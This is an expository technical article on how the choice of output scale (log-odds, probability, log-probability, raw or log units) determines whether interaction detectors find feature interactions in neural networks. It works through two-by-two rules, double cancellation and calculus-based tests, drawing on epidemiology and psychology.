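# How the choice of output scale creates or removes feature interactions in neural networks

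## Interactions, additive effects and output scales

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights that training tunes on examples. It takes in features (such as the words of a film review or the entries in a patient's record) and outputs numbers, such as a score for each possible answer or a predicted price. People who study trained networks want to know what each feature contributed to an output. Sometimes the contributions simply add up. Often, though, the effect of one feature depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give the simple example of "not good", where the negative sentiment comes from the two words together.

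Several research groups have built tools that search trained networks for interactions because, as AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) puts it, "model behavior is rarely the result of isolated components". Every such tool has to measure the network's output on some scale, and the choice of scale can affect whether it finds an interaction. For the same network and inputs, two features can have effects that add exactly on one scale but not on another.

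### Two features, on or off

Suppose a network has just two features, each either off (0) or on (1), and write f(a, b) for the output when the first feature is at a and the second at b. Four outputs then describe the network completely. The main effect of the first feature is the change it makes alone, f(1,0) − f(0,0), and the main effect of the second is f(0,1) − f(0,0). If switching on both features changes the output by exactly the sum of those two amounts, the output is additive. If it doesn't, the features interact, and the excess or shortfall is the second difference:

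f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The expression is called a second difference because it subtracts one difference from another. The effect of the first feature when the second is on is f(1,1) − f(0,1), and we subtract from it the effect when the second is off, f(1,0) − f(0,0). Swapping the roles of the features gives the same number, so we cannot tell from it which feature modifies the other. Epidemiologists apply the formula to the risk of a disease and call a positive value "super-additive" and a negative one "sub-additive" (VanderWeele and Knol, *A Tutorial on Interaction*, 2014).

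Some features, such as whether a patient smokes, have a natural "off" state, but a word in a sentence does not, so researchers have to choose one. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the word with a mask token, a blank placeholder. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) instead fills the gap with values drawn at random from a reference set and averages over the draws. The two procedures can give different outputs for the "off" state, and therefore different second differences.

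The size of a main effect is also partly a convention. A network that computes AND outputs 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. If effects are measured from the state with both features off, neither feature changes the output alone, so the main effects are zero and the interaction is 1. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) instead measures effects from the average output over the data. If all four combinations are equally common, each feature then has a main effect of one half, and the remainder has the pattern of XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one feature is on. OR, which gives 1 when at least one feature is on, has the same main effects and the same remainder with the sign reversed. Whether AND has main effects therefore depends on the reference point and the data distribution.

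This ambiguity does not affect the second difference, which equals 1 for AND and −1 for OR under either convention. Adding any function of a single feature to the output leaves the second difference unchanged. Changing the units of the output can change it, however, and those units remain a choice even after everything about the inputs is fixed.

### More than two features

According to the definition that Tsang and colleagues describe as the most common, a set of features interacts if the output cannot be written as a sum of functions, one for each feature in the set, where each function does not depend on that feature. For a network with only two features, this means that f(x₁, x₂) does not have the form g(x₁) + h(x₂). The features therefore interact in both x₁x₂ and sin(x₁ + x₂). In the second example, the features are simply added together, and the interaction comes only from applying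 the sine to their sum.

In a smooth function, two features interact if the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is nonzero anywhere. Tsang and colleagues point out that this test does not apply to networks built from ReLU units, a very common type. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the boundaries between the linear pieces, and any interaction must come from those boundaries.

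For on/off features, the second difference extends to sets of any size. Write f(A) for the output when the features in A are on and all others are off. The interaction term of a set T is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|A|) f(A), summed over all subsets A of T.

We add the output for the full set, subtract the outputs for the subsets with one feature fewer, add those for the subsets with two fewer, and so on down to the empty set. For one feature, this gives the main effect, and for two, the second difference. This calculation, called the Möbius transform, loses no information, because adding the terms for all subsets of C returns the output f(C), as *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) explains. However, the number of terms grows exponentially, with 2ⁿ terms for n features.

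The "features" can also be components inside a network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies the formula to components of a transformer, the design behind most language models, by ablating them (switching them off) one at a time and together. It tests whether one component takes over when others fail, which would be an interaction between components.

Pairwise scores can miss or misrepresent an interaction among three inputs. The XOR of three inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are on, is an example. With the third input off, the second difference of the first two is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. With the third input on, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2. Someone who averages over the third input gets zero and may conclude that the first two inputs don't interact, although by the general definition they do. Aghilar and colleagues prove that one family of pairwise scores returns zero in this case,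 while another spreads the three-way effect over the pairs, making it look like pairwise interactions.

### The output scales of a two-class model

So far f has stood for "the output", as if a network had only one. A network that sorts inputs into two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, computes a raw score for each class, the logits z₁ and z₂. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. For the first class,

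p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))).

Only the logit difference z₁ − z₂ appears in the last expression. Solving for it gives

z₁ − z₂ = log(p / (1 − p)),

which is the log-odds of the first class. With two classes, then, logit difference and log-odds are two names for one number. (With more classes the softmax weighs each logit against all the others, and this neat identity no longer covers everything one might want to read off.) The function that leads from log-odds to probability is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at p = 0.5. A third option is the log-probability, log p, which is what language models are usually trained to raise for the correct next word.

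Log-odds, probabilities and log-probabilities all rank outputs in the same order, but they space them differently. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, probabilities from 0 to 1, and log-probabilities from minus infinity to 0. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama-2, gives the example of raising a word's probability from 99% to 99.9999%, which takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit, with all other logits held constant. The probability rises by less than one percentage point. The log-probability also barely changes, because log p flattens out near p = 1, though the log-probability scale does spread out differences between very small probabilities.

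"No interaction" therefore means three different things for the same classifier. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024), a work on causal inference, defines the absence of interaction separately for the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds.

### One network, three answers

Suppose a two-class network has log-odds of −4 when both features are off, and each feature adds 2 regardless of the other. This network is additive in log-odds. Applying the sigmoid to the four log-odds values gives the row of probabilities, and taking the logarithms of those probabilities gives the row of log-probabilities.

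| Scale | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.280 |
| Log-probability | −4.018 | −2.127 | −2.127 | −0.693 | −0.457 |

On the probability scale, the features look strongly synergistic. Each alone raises the probability by about 10 percentage points, and together they raise it by 48. The sigmoid accounts for all of this apparent synergy. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability by 10.1 percentage points from −4, where the curve is nearly flat, and by 38.1 from −2, where it is steeper, so whichever feature is added second has the larger effect.

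On the log-probability scale, the interaction becomes negative. Each feature alone multiplies the probability by 6.6, so if their effects were additive in log p, the two together would multiply it by about 44, but they multiply it by only 28. The same two features can therefore have a positive, negative or zero interaction, depending on the output scale.

The sign of the second difference on the probability scale also depends on the baseline. If both effects stay at 2 and the baseline moves from −4 to 0, the probabilities become 0.500, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982. The second difference is then −0.280, because the second step falls on the flat top of the curve. With the same effects and a baseline of −2, the two steps are symmetric about the middle of the curve, so the second difference is zero in probability as well as in log-odds.

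That coincidence at −2 can occur for log-odds and probability, but not for every pair of scales. VanderWeele and Knol report that if two exposures both affect a risk, they must interact in either the risk or its logarithm. If the effects add in probability, then p₁₁ + p₀₀ = p₁₀ + p₀₁. If they also add in log-probability, then p₁₁ × p₀₀ = p₁₀ × p₀₁. Two pairs of numbers with the same sum and the same product are the same pair, so p₀₀ equals either p₁₀ or p₀₁, which means one of the exposures has no effect. Reporting only that an interaction exists "on some scale" therefore tells readers little more than that both features matter.

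Their main illustration uses real data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.0011 for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.0067 with asbestos only, 0.0095 with smoking only, and 0.0450 with both. The second difference in risk is +0.0299, so the interaction is positive on the probability scale. But the interaction ratio on the multiplicative scale is 0.78, where 1 would mean no interaction, so the interaction is negative in log-probability. With odds in place of risks the ratio is 0.80, so the interaction is also negative in log-odds.

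Language models can show the same split. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) pushed models towards a persona by putting examples of it in the prompt and by adding a vector to the models' internal activations. A formula that adds the two effects in log-odds predicted the behaviour well, but a small change in either intervention could suddenly shift the probability of the behaviour. The paper describes the interventions as additive, which is correct in log-odds, and also writes that their effects "interact to create a phase boundary", which is correct in probability.

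### Models that predict quantities

The same issue arises, even without a sigmoid, in networks that predict a quantity rather than a class. The usual choice is between the raw scale, such as euros or square metres, and a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a network perfectly predicts a room's floor area from its width and length. If the width is 2 or 4 metres and the length is 3 or 6 metres, the four areas are 6, 12, 12 and 24 square metres, and their second difference is 24 − 12 − 12 + 6 = 6. Width and length interact because an extra metre of width adds more area to a long room than to a short one. Taking the logarithm of the output removes this interaction. Since log(width × length) = log(width) + log(length), doubling either side adds log 2 whatever the other side is, and the second difference is zero. The same is true for any product of positive features.

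A second network predicts the perimeter of the same rooms. Its outputs are 10 metres for the smallest room, 14 with only the width doubled, 16 with only the length doubled, and 20 with both, so the second difference is zero on the raw scale. On the log scale it is log(20 × 10) − log(14 × 16), or about −0.11. Taking logarithms, which removed the interaction for area, creates one for perimeter, so neither logarithms nor log-odds remove interactions in general.

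The "raw" scale is also not always obvious. Engineers often train a network to predict the logarithm of a price, because prices vary over a wide range, and then convert the result to currency. If the predicted logarithm is additive in two features that both affect it, the price in currency is not additive in them.

### A claim without a scale

The statement "these two features interact" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the output scale. The scale is easy to overlook because papers tend to state it in one line of the set-up. Butler and colleagues call the choice of measured output "problem dependent". They use the logit of the positive class for film reviews and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a given text, for question answering. Aghilar and colleagues compute their differences on the model's prediction error, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses logits. *Propensity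 Inference* (2026), which studies what leads language models to take unsanctioned actions, fits its effects in log-odds. These choices are all defensible, but an interaction in one of these papers is not automatically comparable with an interaction in another.

The omission matters because readers usually want to know about more than arithmetic. They want to know whether the network combines the two features internally and responds to the combination. In the example with a baseline of −4, someone who had measured only probabilities might look for a component that detects the pair, but the network need not contain one. Butler and colleagues distinguish between which combinations of inputs matter, which their method answers, and how the model computes with them. Statisticians have long given the same warning. In *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call the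 term "interaction" in some ways unfortunate, since a departure from additivity need not imply any biological interaction. They add that biological or other information in favour of one scale is rarely available.

A trained network is easier to study than a disease in one respect, because anyone who has the weights can inspect every step between input and output. Even so, this inspection may not identify one scale as the right one. Some interactions disappear under a suitable order-preserving change of output scale, while others remain under every such change, so the first task is to determine which kind an interaction is. If it appears on some scales and not others, the harder question is whether any of those scales better reflects what the network is doing.

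## Which interactions a change of scale can remove

Psychologists faced this problem decades before anyone looked for interactions in neural networks. A memory researcher counts correct answers to learn about something that can't be observed directly, such as how much information a person has retained. Loftus (1978) pointed out in *On interpretation of interactions* that the curve relating retained information to correct answers is usually unknown. Most theories of memory assume only that more information means a higher probability of a correct answer.

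Loftus imagined an experiment on forgetting in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under one of two conditions. Recall is better in the first condition at both delays. It declines with time in both conditions, but more in the second. Whether this means people forget faster in the second condition depends on how the probability of recall relates to the amount of information retained. Loftus drew four rising curves that could relate the two. Under two of them, retained information also declines more in the second condition. Under another it declines equally in both, and under the last it declines more in the first. Under all four, people retain more information in the first condition and lose information with time, so only the conclusion about the interaction depends on the curve.

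Similarly, when we study a network, we may measure probabilities but care about log-odds, or about a scale that nobody has named. If we know only that this other scale is a monotone transformation of ours, we can still ask which interactions must appear on it.

Additive conjoint measurement, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out in 1964, provides the mathematics for deciding which interactions a change of scale can remove. It starts from data in which only the order is meaningful, such as a shopper's ranking of baskets that hold different amounts of bread, wine and beer. Tversky (1967) explains in *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement* that the task is to find a scale for each item and a scale for the whole basket at the same time. If we can give each amount of bread, wine and beer a number so that the baskets' totals reproduce the ranking,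 then the items do not interact on the scale of those totals.

### The two-by-two rule

For two on/off features, a monotone transformation can make the four outputs additive exactly when each feature's effect has the same sign (positive, negative or zero) at both levels of the other feature. That is, f(1,0) − f(0,0) must have the same sign as f(1,1) − f(0,1), and f(0,1) − f(0,0) must have the same sign as f(1,1) − f(1,0).

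To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that φ is strictly increasing and makes the outputs additive. The second difference is then zero, which we can rearrange as

φ(f(1,1)) − φ(f(0,1)) = φ(f(1,0)) − φ(f(0,0)).

The two sides are equal, so they have the same sign. A strictly increasing function never changes the sign of a difference, so f(1,1) − f(0,1) and f(1,0) − f(0,0) have the same sign too. The same argument works for the other feature.

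For the converse, suppose the signs match. If one feature has no effect at either level of the other, the second difference is already zero. Otherwise, we can swap the labels "on" and "off" where necessary so that both features raise the output. Now f(0,0) is the smallest of the four outputs, f(1,1) is the largest, and the other two lie strictly between them. We then send f(0,0) to 0, f(1,0) and f(0,1) to positive numbers a and b in the same order as the originals (or to the same number if they are equal), and f(1,1) to a + b. Since a + b is larger than both a and b, this keeps the order, and straight lines between the points complete the function. The new second difference is (a + b) − a − b + 0 = 0. Geoffrey Iverson uses much the same construction in an appendix to *Buy three but get only two* by Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014).

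We could also have sent f(1,1) to a number slightly above a + b, which gives a positive second difference, or slightly below, which gives a negative one. So when both features have an effect and neither effect changes sign, the order of the outputs is compatible with a positive, negative or zero interaction. A change of scale can therefore remove additivity as easily as it can remove an interaction. For this reason, Loftus treats a lack of interaction as informative only if at least one of the features has no effect.

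The lung cancer figures that VanderWeele and Knol use are a removable case, since smoking and asbestos each raise the risk with or without the other. The second difference was positive for the risk and negative for its logarithm, so we should expect a scale somewhere between them on which it is zero. Raising the risk to the power 0.074 does the job. XOR is nonremovable, because each feature raises the output when the other is off and lowers it when the other is on. "Not good" is nonremovable as well if "good" raises a sentiment score on its own and lowers it after "not". Psychologists call this a crossover, because if we plot the outputs as two lines, one for each level of a feature, the lines cross. (They may cross only when we put one particular feature on the horizontal axis, so it is worth drawing both plots.)

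Knowing more about a transformation can show that it cannot remove some interactions that other transformations could. The logarithm, for example, compresses high values more than low ones. When both features raise a probability, a negative second difference therefore stays negative in log-probability, and only a positive one can vanish or reverse. Loftus goes through several families of curves in this way and finds that knowing a curve is S-shaped does not help, because such a curve bends both ways. The sigmoid is S-shaped, but it bends in only one direction below a probability of one half. If all four probabilities are in that range and both features raise them, a negative interaction in probability is also negative in log-odds.

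A nonlinear step between a cause and its result can also create an interaction, even when the result is measured accurately. Garcia-Marques and colleagues imagine runners who train more if they register early for a race and more if they run with a friend. The four groups train 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a week, so the two effects on training are additive. But extra sessions bring diminishing returns, and the race times are 30, 25, 23 and 22 minutes, so the effects on race time interact. A network has many nonlinear steps between its input and its output.

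### When the lines touch

AND is a borderline case. The first feature has no effect when the second is off and a positive effect when it is on. No strictly increasing function can turn a zero effect into a positive one, so the interaction is nonremovable, as it is for OR. But this holds only if one of the effects is exactly zero. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) therefore classify such cases separately, as "borderline nonremovable". In a psychology experiment, an effect that fails to reach significance may still exist, especially if nearly everyone gets the answer right or nearly everyone gets it wrong.

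The borderline class causes a different problem in networks, because a network's output for a fixed input has no sampling error. Suppose a network computes a soft version of AND, with a probability of 0.010 when neither feature is present, 0.011 when either is present alone, and 0.990 when both are. Each feature has a tiny positive effect on its own, so the rule classes the interaction as removable. But a scale that removes it has to make the step from 0.010 to 0.011 as long as the step from 0.011 to 0.990. On the log-odds scale, these steps are still far from equal, and the second difference is about 9.

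Rounding can produce the opposite error. If the log-odds are 0, 20, 20 and 40, the effects are additive, but in 32-bit arithmetic the last three probabilities round to exactly 1. The resulting probabilities of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 have the pattern of OR, so the rule classifies the interaction as "nonremovable" even though there is none in log-odds.

"Removable" is therefore a weak label, since it means only that some monotone transformation removes the interaction, however contrived. Berrington de González and Cox warn against removing an interaction by using a scale that nobody can interpret. Their example is the cube root, which makes sense if the outcome is a volume but probably not otherwise. The 0.074th power of a cancer risk would not meet that standard. "Nonremovable" is a stronger finding because it means the interaction remains on every monotone scale.

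### The smallest effect in the table

There is a quicker way to apply the rule, which also shows that interactions are not the only effects at risk. Here we need each feature's average effect, taken over both levels of the other feature. Leaving out a common factor of one half, the average effects of the two features and the interaction are

- (f(1,1) + f(1,0)) − (f(0,1) + f(0,0)),
- (f(1,1) + f(0,1)) − (f(1,0) + f(0,0)),
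- (f(1,1) + f(0,0)) − (f(1,0) + f(0,1)).

Each expression splits the four outputs into two pairs and subtracts one total from the other. There are only three ways to do this. Sort the outputs from smallest to largest as v₁ < v₂ < v₃ < v₄. If the two largest form a pair, the difference between the totals is positive on every scale. If v₂ and v₄ form a pair, the difference is (v₂ − v₁) + (v₄ − v₃), the sum of two gaps, and it is also positive on every scale. But if the largest and the smallest form a pair, the difference is

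(v₁ + v₄) − (v₂ + v₃) = (v₄ − v₃) − (v₂ − v₁).

The interaction between two features is the gap one feature makes in the output when the other is present, minus the gap it makes when the other is absent. A change of scale can stretch either gap, so it can make the interaction positive, negative or zero. The difference between two positive gaps is smaller in size than their sum, so the interaction is the smallest of the three effects, the other two being the features' main effects. "Buy three but get only two" (Garcia-Marques and colleagues) shows that researchers can therefore interpret only the two larger effects.

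An interaction between two features that both matter is removable when it is smaller than both average effects and nonremovable when it is larger than at least one of them. If it equals the smaller effect, the case is borderline. The result is the same on any monotone scale because it depends only on the order of the outputs.

When the interaction is not the smallest effect, a change of scale may remove one of the features' average effects instead. In an example from the same paper, the outputs are 16 and 1 in one row and 4 and 4 in the other. The row effect is 17 − 8 = 9, while the column effect and the interaction are both 15. Base-2 logarithms turn the rows into 4 and 0, and 2 and 2. The column effect and the interaction are now both 4, but the row effect is 0, so the row feature appears to make no difference on average.

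One suggestion is to design experiments so that at least one average effect is small, because a real interaction can then more easily exceed it. Someone probing a network can do this easily by choosing words or input values that have little effect on average and checking whether their combination has a large effect.

### How often researchers notice

More than thirty years after Loftus's article, Wagenmakers and colleagues checked whether psychologists had learned from it. They read all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, none of which cited Loftus, and found 66 significant two-by-two interactions. They classed only 4 as nonremovable, 20 as removable, and 42 as borderline. They had to judge 2 of the 4 nonremovable interactions by eye because the articles did not report the necessary tests. For the borderline interactions, the verdict depended on whether some effect was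 really zero.

They also gave 100 people, mostly graduate students and professors of psychology, a questionnaire about made-up experiments. In one, the proportion of words that people remembered fell by different amounts in young and old adults, and a fictional Dr. Doyle drew a conclusion about long-term memory itself. In their written explanations, 4 of the 100 recognised that the interaction was removable. The questionnaire never mentioned scales, so it tested whether people would think of the problem unprompted, and more might have understood it with a hint. They had probably not learned about it from their textbooks, because none of the 14 introductory statistics books the researchers checked mentions it.

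One reviewer objected that, whatever the scale, it is useful to know that older people forget more over a week of what they learned. Wagenmakers and colleagues agree. A removable interaction is a fact about the measured quantity, but treating it as a fact about the process behind the measurement requires an argument for the scale.

### More than two levels

Many features take more than two values, such as a dose, a count or a position in a text. It is tempting to extend the rule by checking that the lines never cross, but that is not enough. Suppose each of two features has three levels, and the outputs are:

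| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column rises from top to bottom, so any two rows and two columns satisfy the two-by-two rule. Now suppose that some monotone transformation makes the whole table additive, with each transformed output equal to a row number plus a column number, rᵢ + cⱼ. The transformation keeps the order of the outputs, so

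- 3 < 4 gives r₁ + c₂ < r₂ + c₁,
- 8 < 9 gives r₂ + c₃ < r₃ + c₂.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling r₂ and c₂ leaves r₁ + c₃ < r₃ + c₁. The output in row 1, column 3 would therefore have to be smaller than the output in row 3, column 1. But they are 7 and 6 respectively, so no such transformation exists.

The requirement that the table fails is called double cancellation, after the two terms that drop out. Loftus gives two three-by-three tables of recall probabilities that differ in only one cell, which is 0.40 in one table and 0.55 in the other. The probabilities rise along every row and column of both tables, but a change of scale can remove the interaction only in the table with 0.40.

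If a table of outputs rises along every row and column and has no ties, some order-preserving change of scale makes it additive whenever one feature has only two levels. Mallows and Vanderbei (2015) prove this in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, however many levels the other feature has. Intuitively, with only two rows we can choose a scale on which the second row is always one unit above the first. This limits one recommendation by Garcia-Marques and colleagues, who suggest adding levels to at least one factor to settle whether an interaction is real. If the other factor still has two levels and no lines cross or touch, the extra levels can make an additive explanation less plausible, but they can't rule it out unless we also assume something about the shape of the curve relating the additive scale to the measured one.

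Additivity is a very strict condition in larger tables. Mallows and Vanderbei counted the ways to fill a table with ranks so that every row and column rises. Of the 42 ways to fill a three-by-three table, 36 are compatible with additivity. For four-by-four tables, only 6,660 of 24,024 are. *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux* (Araujo, Black and colleagues, 2023) proves that the share tends to zero as the tables grow, provided that both features have at least three levels. These figures weight every rising order equally, which no trained network does, so they don't estimate how often a network's interactions are removable. They do mean that a large table that is additive on some scale is unlikely to be so by accident.

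Of the 167 three-by-four rank tables that cannot be additive, 8 pass the double-cancellation check on every three-by-three block. Araujo and colleagues describe a more general obstruction. In an additive table, two separate sets of cells must have equal totals if each row and each column contains as many cells from one set as from the other. A table therefore cannot be additive if the cells of two such sets can be paired so that every cell in one set is smaller than its partner in the other. Araujo and colleagues conjecture that this is the only obstruction in tables of this kind.

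Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can determine whether an additive scale exists for any particular table. Mallows and Vanderbei used it for their counts. The program takes the order of the outputs and looks for row and column numbers whose sums reproduce that order with the widest possible margin. An additive scale exists exactly when the best margin is positive. This method assumes the order is exact, so noisy outputs need a statistical test instead.

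### A test for smooth functions

If the inputs vary continuously and the output is smooth, calculus can replace the tables. Suppose that a smooth φ with a positive derivative makes f(x, y) additive, so that φ(f(x, y)) = g(x) + h(y). Differentiating with respect to x and then to y gives

φ′(f) · ∂f/∂x = g′(x) and φ′(f) · ∂f/∂y = h′(y).

We don't know φ, but we can get rid of it by dividing the first equation by the second:

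(∂f/∂x) / (∂f/∂y) = g′(x) / h′(y).

The right side is a function of x alone divided by a function of y alone, so its logarithm is a difference of two such functions. Differentiating once with respect to each variable removes both. Wherever the partial derivatives are nonzero, an additive scale therefore requires

∂²/∂x∂y log |(∂f/∂x) / (∂f/∂y)| = 0.

The ratio inside the logarithm measures how much y would have to change to offset a small change in x. Changing the output scale multiplies both partial derivatives by the same factor, φ′(f), so the ratio stays the same and the test gives the same answer on every smooth scale.

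The condition is also sufficient if x and y range over a rectangle and neither partial derivative is ever zero there. The logarithm of the ratio is then a function of x minus a function of y, and integrating gives g and h whose slopes have the same ratio as those of f. In the coordinates u = g(x) and v = h(y), f has the same slope in both directions. It is therefore constant along every line where u + v is constant, so it is a function of g(x) + h(y) alone. Since this function's slope is never zero, the function is monotone, and its inverse is φ (after reversing the signs of g and h if necessary).

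For f = xy, the partial derivatives are y and x. The logarithm of their ratio is log y − log x, whose mixed derivative is zero. For positive inputs, a change of scale can therefore remove the interaction, and taking logarithms does so by making the product additive. If the inputs can also be negative, no change of scale can remove it, because the effects cross, with an increase in x raising the output when y is positive and lowering it when y is negative.

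The function f = x + y + xy² has partial derivatives 1 + y² in x and 1 + 2xy in y. For nonnegative inputs both are positive, so neither input's effect changes direction. The logarithm of their ratio is log(1 + y²) − log(1 + 2xy), and its mixed derivative is −2/(1 + 2xy)². An additive scale would require this mixed derivative to be zero, but it never is, so f has no additive scale on any rectangle of nonnegative inputs, however small.

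A double cancellation test on six outputs confirms this. Let x be 0, 1 or 7 and y be 0, 2 or 6. Then f(0,2) = 2 > f(1,0) = 1, and f(1,6) = 43 > f(7,2) = 37. In an additive table, these two inequalities would imply f(0,6) > f(7,0), but f(0,6) = 6 is less than f(7,0) = 7.

Like the ordinary mixed derivative, the derivative test gives zero wherever it applies to a ReLU network, even if no output scale makes the network additive. It is safer to evaluate the network's output on a grid of inputs and look for failures of cancellation.

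### Three features

Most searches for interactions examine two features at a time and hold the rest fixed. Every pair's interaction can then look removable by a change of scale, even when no scale makes the whole function additive.

Take f = xy + z with positive inputs. Each pair of features has an additive scale when the third is held fixed, but the scales differ. With y fixed, the raw output is already additive in x and z, and with x fixed, it is additive in y and z. With z fixed, we can subtract z and take the logarithm to get log(f − z) = log x + log y, which is additive in x and y. This last scale changes with the value of z.

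No single scale works for all three features. To see this, compare the setting x = 1, z = 3 with the setting x = 2, z = 1.

| | x = 1, z = 3 | x = 2, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 4 | 3 |
| y = 3 | 6 | 7 |

If some monotone transformation turned the output into a(x) + b(y) + c(z), then b(y) would add the same amount to both entries in a row, and whichever setting of x and z gave the larger output at y = 1 would also give the larger output at y = 3. The order reverses instead, so no such transformation exists. XOR has the same kind of crossover, but here it appears only when x and z change together as y changes, so a search that varies two inputs at a time and holds the rest fixed will miss it.

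Tversky describes the same problem in two classic theories of learned behaviour. Clark Hull's theory multiplies learning, drive and incentive, while Kenneth Spence's multiplies learning by the sum of drive and incentive. Taking logarithms makes Hull's rule additive, but no monotone transformation makes Spence's additive. Yet if an experiment holds any one of the three factors constant, both theories predict the same order of results, so only an experiment that varies all three can distinguish them.

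### Averages do not obey the rule

So far each entry in a table has been a single output, but researchers often average outputs over many inputs, or over many replacements for a missing feature, as Aghilar and colleagues do. The order of averaging and transforming matters, because the average of the logarithms is generally not the logarithm of the average. Interactions in averages can therefore change in ways that are impossible for single outputs under the two-by-two rule.

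Suppose we test two features on two sentences. In sentence A, the first feature doubles a probability and the second quadruples it. In sentence B, the first feature has no effect and the second halves the probability.

| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, sentence A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Probability, sentence B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average probability | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
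| Average log-probability | −1.263 | −0.916 | −0.916 | −0.570 |

In log-probability, the effects are additive in each sentence, so they are also additive on average. But the second feature lowers the average probability from 0.45 to 0.40 when the first is off and raises it from 0.50 to 0.60 when the first is on. Because the effect reverses direction, the interaction would count as nonremovable under the two-by-two rule applied to the average probabilities, although taking the logarithm of each output before averaging removes it completely.

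The rule is sound, but it covers only transformations of the four numbers in the table, and moving from average probability to average log-probability is not such a transformation. Adding the second feature alone lowers the average probability but raises the average log-probability, which no monotone transformation of the averages could do.

Berrington de González and Cox write that a removable interaction rules out an "average effect reversal", such as a treatment that on average helps men and harms women. This is true if the transformation acts on the averages themselves, or if the treatment shifts everyone by the same amount on the new scale. It can be false when the treatment helps some individuals and harms others, as the second feature does with sentences A and B.

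Textbook examples tend to avoid this difficulty. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 data points whose outcome is the exponential of the sum of x₁, x₂ and random noise. A regression on the outcome finds a significant interaction, but a regression on its logarithm does not. Because the noise has the same distribution at all values of x₁ and x₂, it multiplies every average outcome by the same constant, so the logarithm of the average is also additive. A word in a language model's prompt is unlikely to have such a uniform effect across sentences.

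Testing whether a network's individual outputs have an additive scale therefore requires applying the rule to each input separately, before averaging. Even if every input passes, each may need a different scale. In xy + z, for example, the scale on which x and y are additive changes with z.

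## How the scale changes what interaction detectors measure

The two-by-two rule shows whether some change of scale could remove an interaction, but not how much interaction a particular scale adds. That amount matters when we run an interaction detector on a trained classifier, because part of the detector's score may come from the scale alone. We can separate this part from the rest with a little calculus.

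### What a curved scale adds

Take a smooth output f(x₁, x₂) and read it on another scale as g(f), where g is smooth and increasing. Write f₁ and f₂ for the slopes of f in the two features and f₁₂ for its mixed derivative. By the chain rule, the slope of g(f) in x₁ is g′(f) · f₁. Both factors can change with x₂, so differentiating again gives

∂²g(f)/∂x₁∂x₂ = g′(f) · f₁₂ + g″(f) · f₁ · f₂.

The term g′(f) · f₁₂ is the original interaction converted to the new units. Since g′ is positive, the conversion can change the interaction's size but not its sign. If g only changes the units, for example from euros to cents, then g″ is zero and this term is the whole interaction on the new scale.

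The curvature term, g″(f) · f₁ · f₂, comes from the bend in the new scale. It contains the product of the two slopes, which are the local versions of the main effects, but not f₁₂. Two features with strong effects therefore interact on a curved scale even if their effects are additive on the original one. When one feature moves the output along the curve, it also changes how steep the curve is for the other feature.

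Suppose that a network has many features and is exactly additive in f. At any one input, the interaction between features i and j on the new scale is then just the curvature term, g″(f) · fᵢ · fⱼ, where fᵢ and fⱼ are the slopes of f in the two features. If both slopes double, this term quadruples. Because g″(f) is the same for every pair, a heat map of all the pairs shows only the products of the individual slopes, multiplied by a common factor. When every strong feature in such a map seems to interact with every other strong feature, the scale is the first explanation to check.

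A scale g removes an interaction when the two terms in the formula cancel, which happens when f₁₂ / (f₁ · f₂) = −g″(f) / g′(f). The right side depends only on the output, so the left side must be the same at any two inputs that give the same output. For the floor area xy, the left side is 1/(xy), which is 1/f, and the logarithm removes the interaction because its right side is also 1/f. The function x + y + xy² has no additive scale because its left side varies among inputs with the same output.

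### The sigmoid and the baseline

For the sigmoid, which turns log-odds into a probability p, g′ = p(1−p) and g″ = p(1−p)(1−2p). The curvature g″ is positive below p = 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it. Its magnitude peaks at about 0.096, near p = 0.21 and p = 0.79.

The change of scale can be large enough to reorder a ranking of feature pairs. Suppose that p = 0.2, so g′ = 0.16 and g″ = 0.096. Features A and B each have a slope of 2 in log-odds and do not interact there. Features C and D have slopes of only 0.2, but their log-odds interaction is 0.5. On the probability scale, the interaction between A and B is 0.096 × 2 × 2 = 0.38, while the interaction between C and D is about 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08, plus a negligible curvature term. A detector that runs on probabilities therefore ranks A and B first, even though only C and D interact in log-odds.

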